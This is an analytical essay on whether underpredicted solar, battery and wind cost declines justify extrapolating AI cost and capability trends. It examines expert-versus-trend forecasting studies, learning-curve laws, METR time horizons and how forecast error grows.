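# What underpredicted clean-energy cost declines imply for forecasting AI costs and capabilities

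## The argument from solar and batteries to AI

Forecasters have two main ways to predict a technology's future cost or capability. Trend extrapolation assumes a quantity will keep changing at its past rate and makes no judgement about causes. Expert elicitation is a structured survey in which specialists give numerical forecasts, usually with ranges.

Solar power has become the favourite case for setting one method against the other. Solar modules, the panels as they leave the factory, cost about $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, by the figures in Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, an explainer by the economist Max Roser. Published projections for solar, and later for batteries, kept expecting slower falls than the ones that came. Writers on AI have taken up this history as a precedent. The reasoning often arrives as a single chart, but it has four premises and a conclusion:

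1. On clean-energy costs, extrapolating the trend gave better forecasts than asking experts.
2. AI has measurable series that behave like those costs.
3. The causes that kept the energy trends going have counterparts in AI.
4. AI experts err in the same direction as the energy experts did: they expect too little.

Therefore, forecasts about AI should follow the trend.

Each premise needs different evidence. Comparing old forecasts with the costs that followed tests premise 1. Chip sales, price lists and test scores are relevant to premise 2, and without such data over time there is no trend to extrapolate. Premise 3 depends on investment, production and law. If it is false, the fact that a trend has fit the data so far gives little reason to expect it to continue. Testing premise 4 requires surveys and forecasting tournaments whose questions have since been resolved. If AI experts turn out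 to be unbiased, or to expect too much progress, replacing their forecasts with extrapolated trends gains nothing.

### Who argues this way

In a comment thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one participant objected that tracing a trend line has a shaky record for forecasting AI. Another replied that the record is pretty good, citing Moore's law, US GDP and solar panel deployment.

Kelsey Piper's Vox article *Two ways to go wrong in predicting AI* (2024) discusses the analogy at more length and compares two charts. The first, which Auke Hoekstra made in 2017 and updates every year, shows solar power growing while projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA) repeatedly level off. The second extrapolates a baby's early weight gain to an absurd result. People who expect bigger AI models to keep getting better accuse sceptics of playing "the IEA game". The sceptics reply that this expectation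 is like forecasting that a baby will grow to 7.5 trillion pounds.

Piper sides with neither. She grants that the IEA would have done better to draw a straight line, but she still holds that trend lines cannot settle the question for AI. These views are consistent. Extrapolation worked for solar, but nobody could tell from the line alone that the trend would continue, unlike a baby's growth. Knowing that required understanding how factories make panels and why their costs were falling, so the argument needs premise 3. Her other reservation concerns premise 2. She wrote that in 2024 nobody had good enough measurements of general reasoning to draw a trend line.

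Hoekstra's chart is also weaker support for premise 1 than its fame suggests. According to Jonathan Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, it plots annual installations under one IEA scenario, not costs. The agency also insists that "none of the scenarios should be viewed as a forecast", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*. The chart therefore does not prove that experts misjudged costs. The IEA still publishes scenarios with flat installations, however. thinc.blog's *The Uncertainty Principle* (2025) cites one without additional government policies, in which the world adds an average of 540 gigawatts of solar a year until 2035, roughly the 2024 level, after a tenfold rise since 2015.

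Better evidence comes from Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), who found in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* that models beat expert elicitations, though every method underestimated progress in almost all technologies. About half of the published cost projections for 2050 already match today's prices, according to a study reported by pv magazine. Those projections are very pessimistic, but premise 1 is a comparison, and pessimism alone does not show that a trend line would have been more accurate.

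Julian Schrittwieser, who works at Anthropic and earlier helped build the game-playing system AlphaGo at DeepMind, argued for the trend from another precedent. His September 2025 post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, compared talk of an AI slowdown with the first weeks of Covid-19. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he thought the scale of the pandemic was obvious then to anyone who extrapolated, but most public commentators missed it. He extended the AI trend and predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026.

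His main series was the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model should succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that in February 2026 METR put a new Anthropic model above 14 hours, so the eight-hour mark was passed months early. That is a good result for extrapolating the trend, with two qualifications. *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, by a main author of METR's study, explains that the time horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, at even odds of success, rather than how long it can work alone. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would. Kwa also puts the historical error at about a factor of two in each direction, and worse for recent models, so an estimate of 14 hours could mean 7 or 28. Thompson complains that a chart loses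 precision when it becomes a meme, and "work for full days" is a fair example.

Samuel Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), calls the habit of underestimating AI "exponential blindness". As an example, he cites a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that the apparent exponential in the same METR series, where task length doubles every five to seven months, was really an S-curve close to its plateau. On the day the preprint appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that stayed on the exponential, and Hammond counts the paper as debunked in real time. That judgment is a bit quick, because an S-curve and an exponential look nearly the same until shortly before the bend. New points above a predicted plateau rule out that plateau but not a later one. The episode is a reason to doubt announcements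 that the bend has come, but it doesn't show how far off the bend is.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

Extrapolators need a rule for what "the trend" is, and students of energy costs mostly use one of two. Wright's law takes its name from Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer who published it in 1936 after studying the cost of aeroplanes. It holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything that producers have ever made and not just this year's output:

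cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Here a sets the level and b sets how steeply cost falls. The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

Gordon Moore's original observation concerned the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, use a generalised version, on which a technology's unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

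cost = c × e^(−rt)

where t is the time in years, c is the cost at the start and r is the rate of decline.

At a learning rate of 20%, the usual figure for solar, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 0.8, so 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b ≈ 0.32. Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024 and cost by 0.8^10, which reduces cost to about 11% of its starting level.

Small differences in the learning rate lead to large differences in price over many doublings of capacity. Our World in Data's capacity figures for 1976 and 2019 are almost 21 doublings apart. If the price had fallen 20% with each doubling, a module that cost $106 per watt in 1976 would have cost about $1 per watt in 2019. It actually cost $0.38, which implies a learning rate of about 24%. (Roser's footnote derives 19.3% from the same end points, but its last step uses a growth rate where the exponent b belongs.)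 A forecaster who knew exactly how much production would grow, but used the textbook rate of 20%, would have predicted a 2019 price more than two and a half times too high.

Wright's law ties cost to cumulative production and Moore's law ties it to time, but the two give the same forecast when cumulative production grows exponentially. If production grows as e^(gt), Wright's law gives a cost of a × e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law with r = b × g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. The solar data in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) closely match this result. Over 41 years, cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.318 a year and cost fell at 0.121, or about 11% a year. The ratio of the two is 0.38, and Lafond and colleagues get an exponent of 0.380 when they estimate Wright's law directly. Such matches are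 common because a running total smooths out booms and slumps, so cumulative production can stay close to an exponential even when annual output varies a lot.

Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. If the world added 540 gigawatts of solar every year, each doubling of the total would take twice as long as the one before. Wright's law would then predict an ever slower fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict the same rate of decline as before. Wright's law is therefore more useful for estimating the effect of a subsidy or a ban, but its forecasts are conditional on future production. Lafond and colleagues test it using actual production figures for the forecast period, which a real forecaster would not have.

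Both laws need a unit that stays the same. Nagy and colleagues included a technology in their set of 62 only if it "retained a functional unit" over the whole period, and they warn that no single number can describe a computer's performance. Some products also don't get steadily cheaper. Roser lists bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as products that don't follow Wright's law. The test sets favor technologies that do get cheaper, since Lafond and colleagues drew most of theirs from experience curves that other researchers had already published, and they say their sample isn't representative. We therefore need evidence that a new technology belongs with those in the test sets before assuming that it will follow either law.

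### Three things to forecast about AI

An AI forecast may be about the cost of computing, the cost of using a model, or what models will be able to do. Premise 2 could hold for one of these and fail for another.

In AI, the cost of computing is the closest counterpart to the cost of solar panels. Like panels, chips are made in factories and sold at a price, so one can calculate their price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Chip performance per dollar* that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, which makes a given amount of computation about a third cheaper every year. The growth came in spurts, with hardly any before the middle of 2024.

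The natural unit for the price of using a language model seems to be the token, the unit of text by which companies charge, which is roughly a short word or part of one. But a token from a strong model is a different good from a token from a weak one, so economists track the fixed-capability price. This is the lowest price at which any model reaches a chosen score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten per year, much faster than the price of solar ever fell. They also find that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. The cost of running the newest frontier model, one of the most capable available at a given date, can therefore rise while the price of last year's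 level of ability falls sharply.

AI capability isn't measured in dollars and has no obvious unit. Two series now partly fill the gap in measurement that Piper complained about: METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The index rises linearly while the time horizon rises exponentially, over much the same models, so forecasters who advise following the trend need to specify which measure they mean.

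Some AI abilities have no past trend to extrapolate. An Epoch AI essay, *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI already does with some minimal competence. For tasks AI cannot yet do, it recommends reasoning from first principles, such as estimates of the brain's computing power. Solar forecasters did not have this problem, because solar panels already generated electricity in 1976.

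### Causes, and the direction of error

Roser attributes the fall in solar prices to a feedback loop in which producers learn as they make more, prices fall, buyers find new uses, and production rises again. Causation could run the other way, with falling costs driving up production, and the two are hard to separate in peacetime data. Roser cites a study of American military production in the Second World War, when demand rose because of the fighting, not because weapons had become cheaper. Prices fell faster as output grew, and the decline slowed when demand shrank after the war.

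AI has something like the first half of this loop. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. But the cost of training runs is also growing, by 3.5-fold a year. Solar manufacturers could move down the curve by selling more of a product that kept getting cheaper, whereas frontier AI companies have so far had to spend several times more on each step. Premise 3 depends on whether investors keep funding these increases.

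As for premise 4, Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* quotes the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir on why the forecasts were low. Experts who predict that a cost will drop 80% in ten years "risk getting laughed out of the room", he said, even though solar had done it. If fear of embarrassment explains the low energy forecasts, AI forecasts may not share the bias. AI researchers can predict enormous progress to many audiences without ridicule, and sometimes the prediction helps to raise money. Piper found that reports of large gains from people inside the laboratories were hard to check from outside, and that many of the papers were overhyped. Since AI experts face pressures in both directions, we have to compare their forecasts with outcomes to learn which way they err, rather than infer it from solar.

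## What the energy record shows about trends and experts

Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of energy technology costs, starting from various past dates, with the costs observed in 2019. Only six technologies had both a record of actual costs and a set of expert forecasts. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from the European Commission's research service, lists them: nuclear electricity, photovoltaic modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two types of electrolysis cell (alkaline and proton exchange membrane), which use electricity to make hydrogen from water.

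The expert forecasts came from elicitations. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press article from an Italian climate research centre, describes an accompanying database of 25 sets of elicitation results, gathered between 2007 and 2016 in several parts of the world. The experts could draw on anything they knew, including unpublished work. The other forecasts came from four statistical models that applied either Wright's law or Moore's law to past data alone.

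Each forecast had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome nine times out of ten if the forecaster judges uncertainty well. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges, though the four models varied in how often they did so. The models' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies.

For five of the six technologies, the median cost forecasts from both experts and trend models were too high, though the trend models missed by less. Popular retellings usually leave this out, and people in AI debates tend to cite the energy record as a case where experts failed and simply extending the trend would have succeeded. Meng and colleagues think costs probably fell faster than both approaches predicted because widespread policies and social and market forces changed the structure of the energy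 sector.

The models may have done better partly because their ranges were wider. When Meng and colleagues produced forecasts for 2030 with both approaches, the expert elicitations generally gave narrower ranges, which outcomes are more likely to fall outside. But width can't explain why the models' medians were also closer to the outcomes. The experts seem to have expected too little progress and been too sure of their forecasts.

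The six technologies also amount to fewer than six independent cases, because two are wind power, two are electrolysis cells, and all six went through the same decade of climate policy. Agreement among the four models is weak confirmation, because they are versions of only two laws. Lafond and colleagues found that when Moore's law overpredicts a cost, Wright's law usually does too, by a similar amount. The researchers who compared the models with experts say their result should not count as evidence that models beat experts in all or most cases.

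Expert surveys and long-term trends can both underpredict the same fall in costs, as with onshore wind. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates a recent learning rate of 35–46% over five years for levelised cost, the average cost of a unit of electricity over a plant's life. That is two to four times the long-term rate. The specialists the laboratory surveyed in 2015 did not predict such a fast decline, and a forecaster using the long-term learning rate would also have missed much of it. Specialists lowered their forecasts after costs had fallen. In a 2020 survey, they expected costs 50% lower than the 2015 survey had predicted, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

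The questions researchers asked experts may have contributed to the error. Gambhir, Green and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* that in most elicitations, researchers ask how future costs depend on research funding. Much of the fall in cost accompanied mass deployment, which those questions leave out. The same review also reports that forecasters expected nuclear costs to fall more than they did, so energy experts are not always too pessimistic about progress.

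### Cost projections

The most lopsided comparison in this literature concerns projections from computer models rather than from surveyed experts. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine teams produced them with integrated assessment models, which are large models of the economy, the energy system and the climate whose results inform the UN's climate panel. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and the fastest was below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. The 2020 cost would have been 77% of the 2010 cost under the average projection and about 54% under the fastest, compared with an actual figure of about 20%.

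Many of these models contained Wright's law, but the modellers constrained it with limits on how fast solar could spread and with floor costs, levels below which the price could not fall. Without such limits, a model that assumes falling costs and perfect foresight will project solar being built faster than is physically or socially plausible. Each limit must have looked prudent, but nobody knew the right values, and every one pushed the forecasts toward less solar and higher costs. Actual costs then fell below one assumed floor after another.

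Way and colleagues add that a 2010 forecast using plain Wright's law came far closer to the 2020 cost of solar than any projection from these models or from the IEA at the time. The technology writer Ramez Naam published what he believed was the most optimistic solar forecast of 2011, but even his predicted price was too high. He reports in *Solar’s Future is Insanely Cheap (2020)* that the 2020 price was less than half of his forecast and less than a quarter of the IEA's 2010 forecast.

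Expert forecasts of lithium-ion battery pack prices were too pessimistic by about 25 years. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* draws on a database of 1,100 such forecasts. They vary a lot, but a curve fitted through them reaches about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, in line with IEA predictions. Pack prices reached that level in 2024. The same paper estimates a learning rate of 28%, with production growing 60% a year, and projects a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. If both trends continued, the price would reach $27 by around 2030, because cumulative production would double about every 18 months and four more doublings would be enough. By 2050 it would be about 30 cents, which is not credible. Even advocates of learning curves therefore have to assume that at least one of the trends will slow, and they can't use the curve to predict when.

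Recent projections of solar costs are still too high on the whole, but by less than older ones were. pv magazine's *The future arrived early* (2025) describes a review of 40 studies and 150 scenarios. Most of the studies put the cost of large solar plants in 2050 between $160 and $630 per kilowatt of capacity. The world average is already around $500, below the top of that range. Reaching $160 would require costs to fall by about two thirds, but over 25 years that is only about 4.5% a year, much slower than solar's past rate.

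In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) compared their own trend-based forecasts with about 570 scenario projections from 13 integrated assessment models. For solar, 85% of the projections were above the trend forecast's median. Much of the remaining bias arose because many of the scenarios started from an outdated figure for present-day costs. After Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting values, most of the models agreed fairly well with the trend, so the modellers now expect about the right rate of change.

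### The IEA's installation scenarios

The famous IEA chart shows a different failure, because it plots installations rather than costs. According to Koomey, its lines are flat because each new edition raised the starting point to match the latest data, then kept annual installations at about that level for the rest of the period.

The agency defends these projections as conditional scenarios. The New Policies Scenario, shown in the chart, projects what would follow from policies that governments have adopted or announced. If governments later do more and solar grows faster, the scenario's condition wasn't met, so the outcome doesn't refute it. This is a fair point. Quoting the chart as a list of failed predictions treats conditional projections as unconditional ones.

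Still, the defence explains only some of the errors. Governments did keep adding policies, but edition after edition of the scenario had growth stopping at the date of publication, even though the industry had kept growing after every earlier edition. That is a poor estimate of what existing policies would bring about. Weak policy assumptions also cannot explain the errors in cost projections. For their chart of past projections, Way and colleagues used only the scenarios with the most aggressive climate policies and the fastest technical progress, and the projected costs were still far above the historical trend.

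The two failures reinforce each other, because under Wright's law a forecaster who underestimates production will also overestimate cost. Suppose manufacturers have built 100 units and will add 40 this year. If output stays at 40 a year, the cumulative total after ten years is 500, or 2.3 doublings. With a 20% learning rate, cost falls to 60% of its starting level. If the cumulative total grows by 40% a year, it reaches about 2,900, or 4.9 doublings, and cost falls to 34%. A forecaster who knew the learning rate exactly but assumed flat output would predict a cost about 75% too high.

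In some comparisons, this also makes the models' advantage look larger than it was. When Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, they used actual later deployment as an input, as Lafond and colleagues had done. Most of the later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% forecast range. The teams using integrated assessment models had to predict deployment as well, and much of their error could have come from those predictions.

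Companies that do sell forecasts of solar installations have missed in the same direction as the IEA, but by much less. According to pv magazine, the first-quarter forecasts of the research firm BloombergNEF have averaged about 10% below actual deployment since 2011. If these forecasts are for the year already under way, they are much easier to make than forecasts decades ahead. Even so, a 10% miss is far smaller than the chart would lead readers to expect from experts.

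### How technologies get into the datasets

Confidence in extrapolating beyond a few energy technologies comes mainly from hindcasting, in which researchers choose a past date, fit a rule to the earlier data, forecast the later costs and measure the error. Nagy and colleagues tested six proposed laws this way on their 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran hindcasts for Moore's law on 53 technologies and found that the size of the errors was predictable. Way and colleagues cite later work of this kind with about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, up to 20 years ahead.

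These are good results, but no expert took part in any of the tests, which ranked formulas against each other or compared a formula's errors with the errors expected of it. The results support the claim that cost trends are informative, but they can't show that a trend forecasts better than a specialist who has seen the same trend and knows something more. The evidence also comes largely from one circle of researchers. J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote the studies by Nagy and colleagues, by Farmer and Lafond, and by Way and colleagues.

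The test sets also favour products that get cheaper, whereas Way and colleagues say the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal, oil and gas cost about what they did 140 years ago, and carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Costs have fallen roughly exponentially for a select group of technologies, at rates from about 10% a year for solar, wind and batteries up to 40–50% for transistors and optical fibres.

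This selection bias does only limited damage to extrapolation. A forecaster who extrapolated the price of coal would have drawn a flat line, which has been roughly right for a century. Improvement rates within the selected group are remarkably consistent, so a technology with decades of steady decline behind it is likely to keep going for a while. Selection matters more for a technology with only a few years of data, because it may not belong to that group. Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, list data selection bias and overfitting among the common faults of technology forecasting. An overfitted model has so much freedom that it fits the noise in old data and then forecasts badly.

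Forecasters who "follow the trend" also have considerable choice in how they measure it. Gambhir and colleagues reproduce a survey of published learning rates in which 13 studies of solar range from 10% to 47%, with a mean of 23%. The estimates depend on the data and years each study used. Over ten doublings, a 10% learning rate leaves 35% of the original cost, while a 47% rate leaves less than 0.2%. For onshore wind, the published rates run from −11%, meaning that costs rose with experience, to 32%. Many of these studies also use prices because firms keep their costs secret, but a glut or a price war can lower prices without any change in how the product is made.

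### When one part of a cost stops falling

Solar and onshore wind both belong to the select group, yet Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that by 2050 wind power will cost about five times as much as solar. They reach this result by splitting the cost of electricity into parts and extrapolating each part separately. Their data cover 65 countries for solar and 68 for wind. The starting point is the formula for levelised cost:

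levelised cost = (investment × capital recovery factor + annual operating cost) / annual output

The capital recovery factor is the share of the investment that the plant's owner must pay back to investors each year, including their return. It depends mostly on interest rates, while annual output depends mostly on sunshine and wind. Neither has a dependable long-term trend, and operating costs are small and roughly proportional to the investment. Any lasting decline in cost therefore has to come from the investment. This consists of the main equipment, such as the solar module or wind turbine, and the balance of system, which covers the remaining equipment, installation, permits and everything else needed before the plant can run.

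The costs of solar panels and of the solar balance of system have both fallen by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become cheaper by about 4% a year, but the average balance-of-system cost of wind has not fallen in almost three decades of data. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that size explains the difference. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, so installers could standardise the work. Turbines became cheaper per unit of capacity largely by getting bigger, which made them harder to put up.

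If two parts both fall at 12% a year, their sum falls at 12% a year for as long as they do. A sum of a falling part and a constant part behaves differently. Write it as

cost = A × e^(−rt) + B

where A is the falling part today, r is its rate of decline, t is the time in years and B is the constant part. The whole falls at r multiplied by the falling part's share of the total. That share shrinks as the falling part gets cheaper, so the decline slows down even though nothing has happened to either part's own trend.

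An example with round numbers close to the paper's shows how much this matters. In it, a wind farm today costs $700 per kilowatt for the turbine and $700 for everything else. The turbine gets 4% cheaper every year, as it has for the past 40 years, while the other costs stay constant. The last column assumes the total keeps falling at its average rate over those 40 years, about 2.8% a year.

| Year | Turbine ($/kW) | Balance of system ($/kW) | Total ($/kW) | Current fall in total, per year | Total if the old trend continued ($/kW) |
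|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 3,583 | 700 | 4,283 | 3.3% | 4,283 |
| 0 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 | 2.0% | 1,400 |
| 10 | 465 | 700 | 1,165 | 1.6% | 1,059 |
| 25 | 252 | 700 | 952 | 1.1% | 696 |
| 50 | 91 | 700 | 791 | 0.5% | 346 |

For the first 40 years, the total looks much like an exponential decline with some noise. It falls by an average of 2.8% a year, close to the 3% that Baumgärtner and Farmer measure for wind investment as a whole. Extended another ten years, this trend is about 9% too low, an error that would be hard to notice amid the usual fluctuations. Extended 25 years, it predicts $696, a few dollars less than the balance of system costs alone.

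The paper's averages for 2022 allow a rough conversion into electricity prices. Each year, capital recovery and operation together cost 12% of the investment, and a kilowatt of wind capacity produces 2.1 megawatt-hours. An investment of $700 per kilowatt therefore costs $84 a year, or $40 per megawatt-hour, even if the turbine is free. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's full model, the floor is about $35 per megawatt-hour, and wind reaches $43 in 2050. They forecast $8 for solar that year.

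The solar figure is based on the assumption that costs keep falling with time, as under Moore's law. The authors doubt that deployment can keep its present pace. If it did, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Under Wright's law, with plausible paths for deployment, the 2050 solar forecast becomes $12–15, a difference they consider small compared with the forecast's uncertainty.

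Four years earlier, Way and colleagues, including Farmer, had written that they knew of no empirical evidence for floor costs, and had refused to impose any. The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Modellers chose the old floors for the whole cost of a technology, mostly to prevent runaway results in their models. The new floor is based on measurements of one component whose cost has not fallen. But it is still an extrapolation, since it assumes that installing wind turbines will go on costing what it does now. If builders standardised the work, the floor would drop, and earlier floors in this field have often been wrong. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that their conclusion holds when they leave out the latest years of data, but they concede that the worldwide series are too short for a meaningful test of the global part of the model.

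Splitting a cost into parts takes judgement too. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of electrolysers, finds that equally defensible ways of modelling the components give materially different forecasts even at the same assumed learning rate. Forecasts of electrolyser costs have already been wrong in both directions. At least one of the two types in Meng and colleagues' test turned out cheaper than the median forecasts, while CleanTechnica (2025) argues that cost projections made around 2020 for whole electrolyser systems were far too low.

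### How much of premise 1 survives

For six energy technologies, over at most ten years, extrapolating past rates of change predicted 2019 costs better than expert elicitations from 2007 to 2016 did, though both approaches underestimated progress in five of the six. For solar between 2010 and 2020, Wright's law also did far better than integrated assessment models, whose builders had added floors and limits that turned out to be wrong. These findings support a narrower claim than the one usually made in debates about AI.

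Hindcasts extend the evidence to about 20 years and some 50 technologies, most of them with long records of improvement, but they do not compare trends with expert forecasts. No comparable test of experts against trends exists for a date as far off as 2050. The wind example suggests that forecasts over such horizons depend heavily on whether the forecaster extrapolates the total or its parts.

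## How far ahead a trend can be carried

The data series for AI are much shorter than the cost records behind the energy results. How much this matters depends on how the error in a trend forecast grows. Farmer and Lafond worked that out for technology costs and then tested the result against historical data.

### The error in a trend forecast

Moore's law is a straight line in the logarithm of cost, but real costs are noisier. One way to model the noise is to assume that costs scatter around a fixed line and return to it after a bad year. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, because on average it gave more accurate forecasts:

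y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift (the average change per year) and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation σ. Shocks never fade in this model, so if a shortage makes a product 20% more expensive this year, the best forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes. The values in between cancel out, which leaves only the two end points:

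estimated drift = (y today − y m years ago) / m

The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times this estimate, and it can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive in each of the τ years, and their variances add up to σ²τ. The estimated drift is also off, with variance σ²/m, and the forecaster multiplies that mistake by τ, which contributes σ²τ²/m. In total:

error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

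The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the length of the record m. At longer horizons, error in the estimated drift adds more to the forecast's uncertainty than new shocks do.

Two corrections make the errors larger. Forecasters usually have to estimate σ too, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated σ², by (m−1)/(m−3). That factor is close to 1 for a record of 30 years and equals 3 for a record of four. With three years or fewer the formula breaks down. The other correction is for autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond let a fraction θ of each shock carry over, and τ + τ²/m then becomes

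[−2θ + (1 + θ² + 2θ(m−1)/m)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

The hindcasts covered 53 of 66 technologies, those whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They comprised 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the latest five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as it gives without autocorrelation. Setting the autocorrelation parameter θ to 0.63 brought the predicted errors into line with the actual ones. That value was chosen to fit these same errors, so the match is not independent evidence, although a single value had to fit all twenty horizons.

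In Farmer and Lafond's backtest, forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. Longer records gave smaller errors, so for these technologies it was best to use all the available data. The backtest involves some hindsight, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide which ones were improving. A forecaster at the time could not have known that nuclear electricity would be among the 13 they dropped for not improving.

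### Two illustrations

The cases below are illustrations with round numbers, and they leave out both corrections unless stated.

The first example is a five-year forecast for a mature technology with 30 years of data and σ = 0.15, the value for solar modules. The error variance is 0.0225 × 5.83 = 0.131, so the standard deviation is 0.36 in logarithms. The typical error is therefore a factor of about 1.4 in either direction, and about two outcomes in three should fall within that range. With θ = 0.63, the factor is 1.6.

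For a young, erratic series with σ = 0.5, two years of data and a forecast three years ahead, the variance is 0.25 × 7.5 = 1.875 and the standard deviation is 1.37. The typical error is therefore a factor of about 4, or 4.9 with autocorrelation. This calculation assumes σ is known, because two yearly changes are too few to estimate it.

The second case differs from the first in both noise and length of record, so the table shows the effect of each separately. Each entry is the typical error, given as a multiplicative factor and assuming no autocorrelation.

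| Series | 1 year ahead | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.15, 30 years of data | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| σ = 0.5, 30 years of data | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 6.2 |
| σ = 0.5, 6 years of data | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 13 |
| σ = 0.5, 2 years of data | 1.8 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 48 |

For next year's value, a short record hardly matters. Ten years ahead, it matters more than anything else.

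Most AI series cover two to six years, so the bottom two rows apply to them. AI companies release models every few weeks, which adds data points without lengthening the record. The estimated drift depends only on the first and last points, so an estimate from thirty models released over two years is barely more precise than one from three models over the same period. The extra points do help to measure σ and average out measurement error.

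A σ of 0.5 is not a pessimistic guess for AI. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, with σ roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in natural logs. Transistors improved by 0.50 a year with a σ of 0.24, and DNA sequencing by 0.84 with a σ of 0.83. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by 1.19 a year, and the same relation gives a σ of about 0.9. No technology in their data improved that fast, so this figure is an extrapolation.

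The steeper a trend is, the less a given error in level changes the forecast date. If a quantity doubles every seven months, an error of a factor of four is two doublings, or 14 months. Solar module costs fall by about 10% a year, so an error of only a factor of 1.4 corresponds to about three and a half years. Under these assumptions, a forecaster could predict when AI will reach a given level more precisely than when solar modules will reach a given price.

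The 14-month figure assumes that the drift stays the same, but in AI it seems to have changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of capability with straight-line trends from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of them. Progress was roughly two to three times faster among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several curves fitted the data well, so Epoch AI could not determine the new rate precisely. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024.

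Over three years, growth of threefold a year multiplies the horizon by 27, and growth of tenfold a year multiplies it by 1,000. Choosing between the recent rate and the older one therefore changes the forecast by a factor of 37, far more than the second illustration's typical error of a factor of four. If σ were really 0.5, the change in growth rate between the two periods would be almost three standard errors. Either the drift changed or the series is noisier than the illustration assumes, and in both cases the typical error is larger than a factor of four. Farmer and Lafond advise using the longest record available, but they base this on technologies whose drift was fairly stable.

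### Whether the exponential is about to end

A common objection to extrapolating AI trends is that every exponential levels off sooner or later. Growth that starts out exponential and then flattens traces an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The standard version is the logistic curve:

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where S reaches half of L and growth stops accelerating.

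Scott Alexander replied to the objection in May 2026 in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that exponentials end. The airspeed record, for example, climbed through three or four generations of engine to about 3,500 km/h, and then nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. But he objects to people who assume that a trend will end just as they are writing. He ranks three examples, the worst being a Wharton business school paper that fitted curves that level off to METR's time horizons. The IEA's solar scenarios in Hoekstra's chart come second. Third are UN projections that keep showing falling birth rates levelling off while the actual rates go on falling.

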